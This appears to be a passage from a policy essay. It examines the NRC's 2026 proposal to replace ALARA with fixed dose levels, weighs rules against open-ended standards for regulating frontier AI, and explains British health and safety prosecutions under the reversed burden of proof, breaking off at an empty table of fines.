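President Donald Trump signed the order behind the proposal on 23 May 2025, as part of a plan to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) directed the NRC to reconsider its reliance on ALARA and on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed ones. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order described both as lacking a sound scientific basis and as making nuclear plants protect people against radiation below natural levels.

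Brumfiel reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, links the reforms to urgent demand for electricity from industry and AI data centres, and that he expects the end of ALARA to help the designers of new, smaller reactors most.

### Why the NRC kept LNT

Much of the evidence for LNT comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Their cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. LNT is the assumption that risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

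A rough calculation shows why counting cancers hasn't settled the matter. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, LNT predicts five extra deaths on top of the usual 2,000, but chance alone could easily raise or lower the total by 40. A study would need about 2.6 million people to detect the extra deaths reliably, even if researchers knew the normal death rate exactly and everyone had the same smoking and eating habits.

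One rival model holds that there might be a threshold dose below which radiation causes no cancer, because cells can repair some radiation damage, and another, called hormesis, holds that low doses are beneficial. The NRC found no alternative with enough scientific support to use in regulation. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. The NRC rejected a pure "go/no-go" system, in which a company need only stay below the limit, because it could not show that doses below the limit were free of risk.

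Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, thinks the evidence for LNT is stronger than the NRC acknowledges. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) cites two very large, ongoing studies of radiation workers. Their results so far support a linear relationship between dose and some cancers, even at low doses.

The NRC links ALARA to the linear no-threshold (LNT) model because, under that model, every dose reduction lowers the risk of harm, so a regulator can always ask a company for another. If doses below 10 mSv did no harm, nobody would have a reason to reduce them further.

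But LNT also offers a way to decide when to stop reducing doses. It assumes that each unit of dose adds the same risk, so avoiding a unit is worth the same whether the worker starts from 2 mSv or 20. American regulators measure dose in rem (1 rem is 10 mSv), and the NRC values avoiding one person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, which it calculates by multiplying a value for preventing a death by the cancer risk per rem. A company that applied this figure would stop when avoiding the next person-rem cost more than $5,200, without needing to believe that any dose is safe.

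### The missing stopping point

The NRC agrees that ALARA, properly understood, involves this kind of balancing, but says that the balancing disappeared in practice. Companies faced possible penalties for doing too little, the meaning of "reasonable" was subjective, and inspectors could enforce it selectively. Plants came to be expected to use any available means of reducing dose, so reductions continued "without a reasonable stopping point".

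Nieh compares ALARA to a 55 mile-an-hour speed limit with a second rule telling motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. The comparison weakens the case for ALARA less than he intends, because American states generally do require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit. That rule is easier to satisfy than ALARA, but it also relies on drivers and police to judge what is reasonable.

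The NRC's most specific evidence is that nuclear companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that most will spend well over $5,200 per person-rem. This is consistent with excessive caution, but it doesn't prove that ALARA compelled the spending, because companies also have commercial reasons to reduce radiation, such as shortening a shutdown.

Five years earlier, the NRC had defended ALARA against much the same complaint. In 2015 it received three petitions to abandon LNT, remove ALARA and double the workers' limit to 10 rem a year. The petitioners also wanted to raise the public's limit to the same level and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. They relied heavily on the theory of hormesis. The NRC refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for the theory and no support for it among the main scientific advisory bodies. Some members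 of the public had argued that ALARA was too expensive and held back innovation. The NRC answered that a company complied by taking reasonable measures, and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose or use every available method.

The NRC now says that this description of the duty is still correct but that the duty has not worked that way. Its view of the practice has therefore changed, and it presents Trump's order as an opportunity to correct that practice. This is a reasonable argument for reforming the duty, but a weaker one for removing it.

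The NRC could instead have kept ALARA and defined "reasonable". Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected it to do that, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, wanted it to (McDermott). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC considered clarifying the term but thought the disputes would continue. The NRC may be right that old habits would survive a new definition, but its replacement relies on the $5,200 figure, which it could have applied under ALARA.

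### The graded approach

The replacement is a "graded approach to dose management", which requires companies to take stronger precautions as expected doses pass fixed levels. The NRC gives three examples for workers.

| Expected dose in a year | In mSv | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 millirem | 1 | The company must train the worker in radiation safety |
| Above 500 millirem | 5 | The company must monitor the worker's individual dose |
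| Above 5 rem | 50 | The company must use a special procedure for exceeding the annual limit |

The first two requirements already exist. The average American reactor worker with a measurable dose receives 1.4 mSv a year, which is above the first step but far below the second. General rules on surveys, warning signs and access to radioactive areas would still apply, and the NRC plans further guidance on measures such as shielding.

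The guidance would also let a company refuse a measure that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it avoids. In British terms this is a disproportion factor of 1, although the American figure is based on a much higher value for preventing a death than Britain uses.

It is less clear whether a company would have to adopt a measure that costs *less* than the dose reduction is worth. Suppose a worker expects 2 mSv from a job, and a $200 shield would halve it. The shield avoids a tenth of a person-rem, worth $520, so ALARA would favour using it. The NRC says the graded approach restores the original purpose of ALARA, which suggests that the plant should still use the shield. But the NRC also defines the approach as a way to keep everyone within the limit, and 2 mSv is far below the 50 mSv limit, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to justify leaving out the shield.

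Under the proposal, a company would not have to analyse projected doses to the public below 25 millirem (0.25 mSv) a year, a quarter of the public limit. At or above that level, it would compare costs and benefits.

The NRC would also raise its standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for a hypothetical person who lives at the plant's edge. The NRC calculates that the added risk of fatal cancer from seventy years of exposure at the standard would rise from about 4 to 9 in 10,000. A plant above 25 millirem would have to consider corrective measures, but if none were worth their cost, it could propose a higher figure for itself, as long as it stayed below the public limit of 100 millirem.

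Bahadori supports having a stopping point for public doses but wants wider consultation on where to set it. He also thinks the current strict standards are useful because they make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants are harming people nearby.

### Would doses drift upwards?

Lyman predicts that companies will lose an incentive to maintain the practices that have kept doses low. The NRC replies that it expects other rules and industry practice to keep doses far below the limits. Work in high-radiation areas is slower and more expensive, because companies must restrict access and do more surveys. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that companies would keep looking for reductions and would not "let everything run up to the limits".

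True's assurance is credible for existing reactors. They already have shielding, robots and improved water chemistry, and removing most of these would not save money. The NRC says that existing radiation programmes would not have to change to comply with the new rule.

Yet the NRC also attributes today's low doses to practices based mainly on ALARA, and says that those practices probably reflect overly cautious decisions. If the reform makes companies less cautious, some doses should rise. Otherwise, it will save little beyond paperwork. A modest rise would not necessarily be a mistake, since a company that now spends $20,000 to avoid a person-rem could use the money better.

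Doses are most likely to rise at new reactors, because a designer can leave out a shield or a filter before the plant is built. In older studies of 412 facilities, the Environmental Protection Agency found that emissions from most of them gave the public less than 1 millirem a year, and none gave more than 10. The old standard therefore restricted few existing operators, and raising it gives them little reason to emit more. The designer of a new plant, however, could build it more cheaply by aiming at 25 millirem instead of 10.

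The proposal would also let workers exceed their annual limit by using some of the dose they had left unused in other years. Under a "planned occupational dose limit extension", a worker could receive up to 10 rem in a year if the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. A worker who had received 0.14 rem in each of the previous four years could receive 10 rem this year, 10 next year and about 4.7 the year after. Under LNT, those three years would add about 1.2 percentage points to the worker's chance of dying of cancer. Each extension would need written approval in advance, and the company would have to tell the worker about the risks.

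The NRC expects plants to use extensions sparingly, for work such as refuelling and upgrades. An existing procedure also allows 10 rem in a year, but it requires a lifetime dose history and has a lifetime cap. No company has used it since the NRC introduced it in 1991. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, objects to an extension that ignores lifetime exposure. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, which would make their consent less free. Emily Caffrey, who supports replacing ALARA with numbers, told Brumfiel that she would accept 10 rem occasionally but not every year.

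ALARA's removal also weakens the case for the American limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year for workers. The NRC kept its limit at 5 rem partly because actual doses were already below 2. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, thinks the country may need to adopt the international figure if ALARA goes. But she also sees faults in current practice, such as putting workers in respirators that slow them down and expose them to heat stress more dangerous than the radiation.

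### A small saving

The NRC estimates that the rule would save industry $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and itself $704,000. Bahadori calls these savings "quite small" compared with annual operating costs, and notes that workers who felt less safe might demand higher pay. A raise of $265 a year for each of the 36,000 reactor workers with measurable doses would cancel the industry's savings.

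The NRC puts the cost of each person-rem of dose at $5,200. Those workers receive about 5,000 person-rem a year between them. If that rose by about 1,800 person-rem, or 36%, the added cancer risk would cost as much as the $9.53 million the industry would save. This comparison is rough, because the saving covers hospitals and other users of radioactive material as well as reactors. The NRC also lists benefits it could not quantify, and faster construction of new reactors could be worth far more than $9.53 million.

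Industrial radiography accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the rule's estimated net reduction in paperwork hours. Average doses in that industry rose in the 1990s even with ALARA in force. The NRC relies on commercial incentives to protect workers, but these may protect radiography workers less than reactor workers, because radiography firms have no costly reactor shutdowns to shorten.

### The Energy Department went first

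The Department of Energy, which sets the rules for its own nuclear sites, rewrote its regulations in a similar way in 2025 without consulting the public. Zhang explains that these rules also cover reactors that contractors run outside the national laboratories, including those in a pilot programme for new designs. In April 2026 a department spokesperson said the department was still evaluating which changes its radiation standards needed, according to Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026).

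The NRC took comments on its own proposed radiation rule until 31 August 2026. The rule still appeared to be only a proposal in November, but it could take effect early in 2027. In October the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under Trump's order. That rule lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors in licence applications (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026)).

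### What researchers could measure

If the NRC adopts the rule, researchers could see what happens to doses when a country removes a reduction duty but keeps the dose limit, which they could not learn from the long decline in doses. They could use the international ISOE database to compare American reactors with similar ones in countries that keep the duty. The American collective dose has been flat at about 0.53 person-Sv per reactor since 2016, so a sustained rise would stand out. If it reached 0.65 while doses at the foreign reactors stayed flat, and shutdowns had not become longer or more frequent, the loss of the duty would be a likely cause.

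Unchanged doses would be harder to interpret, since operators might keep their old equipment and habits. New reactors would offer a better test if companies built the same design in the United States and in a country with ALARA. Before either plant opened, researchers could compare the shielding and filters that each regulator had accepted.

The Energy Department's earlier change could provide the first results. Comparing states would be harder. Many states regulate hospitals and other users of radioactive material themselves, but the NRC wants their rules on dose management to be essentially identical to its own. States that adopted the change later could still serve as a comparison for a while.

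This would test whether companies maintain protection that the law no longer requires. It would not test offsetting, because the limits on workers' doses would still not restrict companies' growth.

The proposal would also make some of the evidence harder to collect. Companies would not have to report workers' monitoring results below a minimum dose. Plants with emissions below 25 millirem would keep their data for inspectors instead of submitting annual reports. If the reporting minimum were 5 mSv, for example, the average dose could double from 1.4 to 2.8 mSv and most of the increase could be missing from the NRC's records.

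## Is an open-ended duty better than a detailed rule for frontier AI?

An open-ended duty is probably better for decisions nobody has faced before, such as how to guard against an ability no earlier AI model had. A detailed rule is better for decisions that recur in much the same form, such as what to report about each new model. British safety law combines the two, because regulators turn repeated judgments under ALARP into something close to rules. Nuclear companies and inspectors have sometimes applied these near-rules more rigidly than the law requires.

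### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule from a standard by when somebody settles its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts. "Test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it" is a rule, and a developer can tell whether it has complied by checking whether it ran the tests. With a standard, lawmakers state an aim, and a regulator or court decides what it required when judging what somebody did. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a standard, and so is ALARP. (The technical standards that engineering bodies publish are usually closer to rules.)

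The choice between a rule and a standard is separate from the choice between a threshold and a reduction duty.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Keep each worker's dose below 20 mSv a year | Keep risk at an acceptable level |
| Reduction duty | Adopt every measure that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem avoided | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable |

A rule could therefore replace ALARP without bringing back headroom. Lawmakers could require developers to adopt every safeguard that costs less than a set amount per unit of risk removed. But nobody can yet measure the risks of frontier AI well enough to apply such a rule.

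### Kaplow's model

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of the two forms. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to investigate the problem in advance. Standards cost more to follow and to judge, because each company has to work out what the law requires and each regulator or court has to work it out again. The choice then depends largely on how many similar decisions the law will govern. A rule is cheaper when

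*N* > (*W*ᵣ − *W*ₛ) ÷ (*p*ₛ − *p*ᵣ)

where *N* is the number of decisions, *W* is the cost of writing the law, *p* is the cost of making and checking each decision, and the subscripts stand for rule and standard.

Suppose five frontier developers must decide how thoroughly to test a new kind of AI agent. A detailed rule costs £5 million to research and write, and each decision under it costs £50,000. A standard costs £500,000 to write, but each decision costs £350,000 because the developer must analyse the risk from scratch and the regulator must review the analysis. The total costs are equal at 15 decisions (£4.5 million ÷ £300,000).

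| Similar decisions | Total cost with a rule | Total cost with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £5.5 million | £4 million |
| 15 | £5.75 million | £5.75 million |
| 30 | £6.5 million | £11 million |
| 1,000 | £55 million | £350.5 million |

If each developer makes two such decisions a year, a rule that stays useful for three years covers 30 decisions and saves £4.5 million compared with the standard. If new methods make it obsolete after one year, it covers only 10 and costs £1.5 million more. Thousands of workplaces use the same kinds of ladder, so a detailed rule about ladders soon saves more than it costs. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, both of which favour a standard.

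These costs matter much less than whether the standard or the rule leads developers to make better decisions, because a bad decision could do far more harm. At £50 million of harm per bad decision, the standard's £1.5 million advantage over 10 decisions disappears if developers make bad decisions just 0.3 percentage points more often under the standard than under the rule.

Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. A developer unsure how a regulator will interpret a standard may guess in its own favour. But if lawmakers write a rule before anyone understands the danger, developers who follow it may reliably do the wrong thing.

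Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law should be. A rule that requires extra tests only for models above a certain amount of computing power will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Lawmakers could reduce both errors by adding conditions, and the law would still be a rule, though it would take more work to write. A regulator who applied a standard by looking only at computing power would make the same mistakes.

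### Fairness and discretion

Rules have two advantages that this cost comparison leaves out. A developer that knows in advance what the law requires can plan for it, and it seems fairer to punish a company for ignoring a published rule than for misjudging what was reasonable.

Rules also make it easier to treat rivals alike. Suppose two developers finish similar models in the same month. One inspector accepts the first company's tests, but another asks the second for two more months of testing. The second company loses customers even though its model is no more dangerous.

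Officials have less room to abuse their power under a detailed rule. A regulator with wide discretion can favour a well-connected company, or give way to a minister who wants a model released. To do the same under a detailed rule, the regulator would have to change the published text or openly ignore it.

Precise rules are easier to game than open-ended duties. If a rule lists 500 dangerous questions that a model must refuse, a developer can train the model to refuse those questions and do little about others. A regulator applying an open-ended duty can object that the model is still unsafe.

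### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that frontier AI regulation should start with high-level principles, which are much the same as Kaplow's standards, and probably become more rule-based over time. Lawmakers would first require developers to keep their systems safe and secure, or to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent auditors would closely monitor how each developer did this. Regulators might require a safety case before each deployment, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build the expertise to judge developers' practices.

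The proposal sets a threshold, "an acceptable level", without giving it a number. A developer that reached that level could stop reducing risk, so the proposal does not impose a duty to keep reducing it.

Schuett and colleagues would make some requirements specific from the start, such as the categories of information developers must report about their models. They would leave developers free to choose how to prevent misuse and screen training data, because the best techniques keep changing. When they wrote, much of the training that made models refuse harmful requests used people's ratings of the models' answers. Newer research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A rule that required the older technique could have discouraged developers from trying the newer one.

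Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety methods, and that the few companies involved are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. They also assume that regulators can assess a company's practices much more easily than they can write detailed rules. British nuclear regulation gives some reason to doubt this. In his 2025 review, Fingleton complains that regulators are too often happy to say "not good enough" but unwilling to say what would be. A new AI regulator would have much less experience than nuclear inspectors, who have decades of it.

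Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and they admit that this could support either approach. Companies might exploit the freedom a principle gives them, or they might treat a rule as a box to tick. The paper's case for principles therefore depends heavily on close oversight. If a government adopted the principles without paying for capable regulators, developers would largely decide for themselves what "safe" means.

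American nuclear regulation developed in roughly the opposite direction, from detailed rules written by the government's own experts to a more principle-based approach. The NRC's current plan to replace ALARA with fixed dose levels would partly reverse that shift. The right starting point seems to depend on who has the expertise. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures already existed, if outsiders such as universities could improve them as well as developers can, and if legal certainty were a main aim.

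### How ALARP produces near-rules

British regulators normally accept relevant good practice as enough, so they don't decide every ALARP case from first principles. The most authoritative form of good practice is the Approved Code of Practice. A company that follows a code's advice has done enough on the matters the code covers, while one that departs from it must be able to show a court that it complied in some other way. Good practice can also come from official guidance, technical standards, trade associations or an unwritten custom that is well defined and established in the industry.

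HSE accepts a common practice as good practice only if it is satisfied that the practice takes account of the risk, the sacrifice and what is technically feasible. The practice should remove hazards where possible and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It must also be clear when the practice applies. HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means doing more than the legal minimum.

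Good practice can greatly reduce the cost of a standard. In the example above, suppose the first decision costs £350,000, the regulator recognises the result as good practice, and each later decision costs £100,000. Thirty decisions then cost £3.75 million in total, compared with £6.5 million under the rule and £11 million under the standard alone. The risk is that everyone copies a first decision that rests on far less research than the £5 million rule. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) endorses using earlier decisions and good practice to avoid needless analysis from first principles.

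Good practice can also change without new legislation, and HSE expects this to happen as technology improves, controls become cheaper or people learn more about a hazard. New plants must start from current good practice. When a code becomes stricter, the owner of an existing plant must check whether the plant can meet the new version, and upgrade it if that is reasonably practicable.

Following good practice does not always satisfy ALARP. Where a single event could harm many people and existing good practice does not fully cover the situation, HSE expects the company to follow whatever good practice applies and then look for further measures. HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that an accident is unlikely.

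### When good practice hardens

Fingleton argues that companies and regulators in the nuclear industry apply relevant good practice far too rigidly. Companies read ONR's guidance for inspectors as a list of requirements, and some people mistakenly call relevant good practice "regulatory" good practice. A shortage of experts makes this worse, since it takes less skill to follow guidance than to defend an alternative. Good practice can also ratchet upwards, as the dose targets did. If one company adds a feature to its latest design, the next may treat it as the minimum.

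The dispute over lifting spent fuel in the ABWR is his clearest example. Some inspectors cited Sizewell B's 30-centimetre lift limit as good practice. The ABWR's fuel pool is on the operating deck, high in the building, as is normal for boiling-water reactors, and its designer, Hitachi-GE, argued that international experience showed this arrangement to be ALARP. The inspectors' alternatives included the 230-metre ramp, a second lifting system and major changes to the buildings. HSE insists that good practice be relevant, which should have ruled out the comparison with Sizewell B.

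The ABWR's extra ventilation filters are weaker evidence that good practice had become a fixed requirement. Fingleton uses them to illustrate how companies give in to avoid an argument, and he doesn't identify any good practice that an inspector insisted on. Giving in can make commercial sense. If an argument would delay approval by three months, at a cost of £10 million a month, a company would rather spend £20 million on filters, however little safety they add.

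Companies sometimes rule out options without the regulator asking them to. One company told Fingleton's taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, because changing an existing design carried risk and it thought the regulator would object. The regulator said the company had never asked.

These cases show that good practice can harden into a fixed rule, but not how often this happens. Both ABWR disputes concern a single reactor design, and outsiders cannot easily check Fingleton's account because he leaves out references to the supporting evidence, partly so that people would speak openly. ONR also eventually accepted the original lifting arrangement, which shows that a company can depart from supposed good practice.

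Fingleton wants companies, not regulators, to identify the good practice that applies to them, drawing on other hazardous industries such as aviation, oil and gas, and pharmaceuticals. He also wants companies and regulators to agree on it early in a project and keep the requirements from growing. This would give companies more certainty. But if both sides held strictly to the agreement, companies might not have to adopt a much better safeguard that appeared halfway through construction.

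ONR responded in 2026 with a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. The policy emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and it lists sources inspectors may consider, from Approved Codes of Practice to industry and international material. ONR says the policy does not lower safety standards. An inspector who follows it should be less likely to treat another reactor's lift limit as binding. The policy will do less to prevent unnecessary filters, because agreeing to them will still be cheaper for a company than a long delay. The wide choice of sources also gives companies and inspectors more to disagree about, which could make each decision more expensive.

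### What could count as good practice in AI?

Schuett and colleagues list many practices that regulators might require of frontier developers, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, letting independent teams try to break the safeguards, monitoring for misuse, and protecting models from theft. Most of these describe a task without specifying a technique. "Monitor for misuse" could remain good practice for years, but it gives a developer little guidance on how much monitoring is enough. A rule that named a particular filter would give more guidance, but it might be out of date within months.

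Suppose a technique remains the best available for nine months, and a regulator needs six months to confirm that it works and recognise it. With ten relevant decisions a year, that recognition would guide only two or three decisions before a better technique appeared. The regulator could act faster by recognising techniques provisionally, with an expiry date, but would then recognise some that turned out not to work.

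Another option is to specify the result and let developers choose the method. Schuett and colleagues suggest, for example, a required level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This requirement would still apply when developers changed techniques, but it is a threshold. A developer that exceeded it could weaken its safeguards and still comply, unless it also had a duty to look for further improvements. The test would also need regular changes, because attackers invent new jailbreaks and developers can train their models to pass a familiar test.

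Secrecy is a harder problem because AI developers compete directly, and a safeguard that blocks attacks without annoying customers is commercially valuable. Nuclear operators, by contrast, have long exchanged dose-reduction techniques through the ISOE database. Some secrecy also protects the public, since attackers can more easily evade a filter if they know how it works. But if developers share nothing, they cannot copy each other's methods, so each must repeat the £350,000 analysis and the savings from good practice disappear.

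A regulator that inspected every developer could compare their results without revealing their methods. HSE already advises that designers can measure a new plant against the safety levels of the best existing designs. If one developer's model answers 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and another's answers 1 in 50, the regulator could ask the second developer to explain the difference. The second developer might have a good explanation, such as that its rival's filter also blocks thousands of legitimate medical questions. The comparison would be fair only if both results came from the same test.

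Recognising good practice also affects the incentive to invent it. Schuett and colleagues expect principles to encourage developers to invest in better safety methods, because each can choose its own way to comply. But if a developer invents an effective, expensive safeguard, the regulator may soon expect it to keep using that safeguard. The developer might welcome this if the requirement cost its rivals even more. Otherwise it has a reason to keep the safeguard secret, or not to look for one.

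There are so few frontier developers that a practice they all share could still be inadequate. HSE recognises something as good practice only if it judges that it satisfies the law, so skipping an expensive test would not become good practice just because every company did it. Frontier AI also resembles the high-hazard cases in which HSE asks for more than good practice, because one event might harm many people and existing practices may not cover what a new model can do.

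## Who has to prove that enough was done, and what are the penalties?

In a British prosecution, the company has to prove that it did enough. The prosecutor needs to show only that the company exposed people to a real risk. The company is then guilty of a crime, even if nobody was hurt, unless it proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The fine has no upper limit, and a director can go to prison for up to two years.

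### How a prosecution works

Some prosecutions are for breaking a specific regulation. HSE's *Fine for animal bedding manufacturer after worker loses fingers in machinery* describes one from November 2026, in which a planing machine kept running when a worker opened its access door. Others are for breaching the general duties in the 1974 Act.

HSE's *Esso fined £1 million after major gas leak at Fawley refinery* describes a prosecution under section 3. Corrosion in a steel tower at the refinery was found as early as 2010, but Esso did not deal with it properly. In November 2022 the tower partly collapsed and broke some pipes, releasing about 2,400 kilograms of flammable gas over 33 hours. The gas did not ignite and no injuries were reported, but this was no defence because the offence was exposing people to the danger. Esso pleaded guilty in June 2026.

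If Esso had contested the charge, the prosecutor would first have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that people were at risk. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, it would then have been "for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Esso would have had to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not.

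The table shows the difference this makes once the prosecutor has proved the risk. Here, "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95% certainty, although courts don't use a number.

| How likely the jury thinks it is that the company could reasonably have done more | Verdict if the prosecutor had to prove it | Verdict under section 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | guilty | guilty |
| 70% | not guilty | guilty |
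| 40% | not guilty | not guilty |

The company also loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a court would excuse a company from any measure that cost more than three times its benefit, and the evidence suggests that the true ratio of cost to benefit is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The company has not shown that the ratio is probably above 3. Having to prove their case gives companies a reason to analyse their options and keep records, since a company that never considered a measure will struggle to show a jury why it was too expensive. The National Coal Board lost *Edwards* for much the same reason.

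Few companies seem to go to trial to prove they did enough. All five defendants in *2025's five most important UK health and safety prosecutions* (Clancy and Curran, 2026) pleaded guilty. One of them, Tata Steel, contested a later case, in which two workers at its Port Talbot steelworks had breathed in gas at 18 times the safe limit. A jury convicted the company in October 2026 (Peters (2026), in *Port Talbot steelworkers breathed in gas at 18 times the safe limit*). When defendants plead guilty, courts don't have to decide what was reasonably practicable, which may help explain why there is so little case law on gross disproportion.

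### The presumption of innocence

The main challenge to section 40 was *R v Davies* (2002). Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB crushed one of his subcontractors to death. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove he could not reasonably have done more. The Court of Appeal accepted that this made "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", because a jury could convict him while it still had a reasonable doubt, but it found the inroad justified.

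The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) summarises the reasons for making the defendant prove that it did enough. People who go into business choose to enter a regulated activity, and the prosecutor still has to prove that they owed a duty and that someone was at risk. The defendant knows what it did and why, and in a complicated case may have the only relevant expertise. If the prosecutor had to disprove the defence, the trial would be about what the regulator thought the company should have done, but Parliament wanted it to be about the company's own conduct. Finally, the defendant did not face prison.

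That final reason soon stopped being true, because the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 introduced prison sentences for breaches of the general duties. Later that year, Lord Hope still approved the result in *Davies*, saying the heavier penalties did not make the reversed burden disproportionate.

*AH Ltd* concerned a nursing home resident who died after scalding water entered her bath. The company and one of its directors wanted the court to reduce the burden in section 40 to an "evidential" one. They would then have needed only to produce some evidence that they could not reasonably have done more, and the prosecutor would have had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Their lawyers pointed out that prosecutors already tell juries what the defendant should have done, that both sides usually call experts, and that HSE has ample powers to investigate. They also noted that prosecutors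 bear the full burden in death by dangerous driving cases, even though road accidents injured about 160,000 people in 2018.

The court refused permission to appeal, mainly because Lord Hope's approval of *Davies* was binding, so it did not have to answer these practical points. The points still weaken the claim that an ordinary burden would change what trials are about. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* quotes an earlier judge who also saw no "pressing social need" to reverse the normal rule. The argument about expertise is harder to dismiss, because an outside expert may not know what alternatives a company had or what they would have cost.

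The case for reversing the burden is weakest for individuals. To convict a director under section 37, the prosecutor must prove that the company committed an offence with the director's consent or connivance, or through their neglect. But the company's guilt may depend on the reversed burden, so a director could go to prison even if the jury was unsure whether the company could reasonably have done more. Parliament could avoid this by keeping section 40 for companies and requiring the prosecutor to prove every element of the offence whenever a defendant faces prison.

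### How much the prosecutor must specify

Lord Hope's case, *R v Chargot* (2008), began with the death of Shaun Riley, a worker driving a dumper truck. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, Riley was not wearing a seat belt, and nobody had trained him or assessed the risks. Two companies and a director appealed against their convictions. The House of Lords had to decide whether the prosecutor must identify and prove particular failures or need only prove that there was a risk.

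The Lords decided that it was enough for the prosecutor to prove that there was a risk. Sections 2 and 3 describe a result, people's safety, and the prosecutor has to show that the company did not achieve it (LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008)). One example in the judgment, which the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2022) quotes, is an air conditioning system containing enough bacteria to endanger the public. The prosecutor could prove that the bacteria were there without proving which defect let them grow.

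This has two limits. The risk must be "material", meaning one that any reasonable person would recognise and guard against. The defendant must also have fair notice of the case, so a prosecutor who relies on a particular defect must give details of it in the charge.

A charge can still be very broad. In November 2026 Wessex Water pleaded guilty over an explosion that killed four men at its Avonmouth sewage works in December 2020. The two main charges, which HSE published, cover almost eight years and refer to risks from the "use and operation of silos" for treated sewage waste. Neither lists a precaution the company should have taken.

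*Chargot* makes the reversed burden heavier. If ten measures could have reduced a risk, the company in principle has to show that all ten were too expensive, including any that the charge does not mention.

### The European challenge

British defendants complained that the law was too harsh, but the European Commission argued that it was too lenient. A 1989 EU directive obliged employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to work, and the Commission claimed that Britain had broken it by requiring this only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

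The European Court of Justice rejected the Commission's claim in June 2007, in case C-127/05. *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)* summarises the ruling: the directive set out a general duty but did not require employers to be liable when they were not at fault, and the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the directive.

The ruling was narrower than the endorsement of the phrase described in HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007). McDonald's *Being reasonable* explains that the Commission lost because its argument was neither clear enough nor backed by enough evidence. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court, agreed that the claim should fail but doubted whether employers could rely on anything beyond technical feasibility. On that view, a company could refuse a safeguard only if it was impossible, however expensive it was. Britain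 has since left the EU, so the Commission cannot try again with a better argument.

### Notices

Inspectors can order a company to act without going to court. An improvement notice requires the company to fix a breach of the law by a deadline. A prohibition notice stops an activity that could cause serious injury, immediately if necessary. HSE issued about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices in 2024/25, compared with 246 completed prosecutions.

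Failing to comply with a notice is a separate offence. Seven weeks after the Avonmouth explosion, an inspector served a notice giving Wessex Water until 12 March 2021 to show that it had properly assessed the site's fire and explosion risks. The company failed to do so, and this became the third charge against it.

A company can appeal against a notice to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force. Cambridgeshire County Council appealed against enforcement action over the guided busway it ran, a concrete track for fast buses beside paths for walkers and cyclists. The busway lacked adequate lighting at crossings, suitable speed limits and proper separation, and three people died over ten years. HSE criticised the council for appealing instead of dealing with the risks, because more people were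 killed or badly hurt in the meantime.

### Fines and prison

Courts in England and Wales set fines using a sentencing guideline that took effect in 2016. The judge first assesses the company's level of blame, the seriousness of the harm it risked, and the likelihood of that harm. The company's turnover then determines the starting point. For the worst combination, the guideline as first issued started at £4 million for a company with a turnover of £50 million or more, and at £250,000 for one with a turnover of up to £2 million. The judge then adjusts the figure for other circumstances and reduces it for a guilty plea.

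As a result, fines do not track the harm done, as these recent cases show.

| Defendant | What happened | Fine |
|---|---|---|
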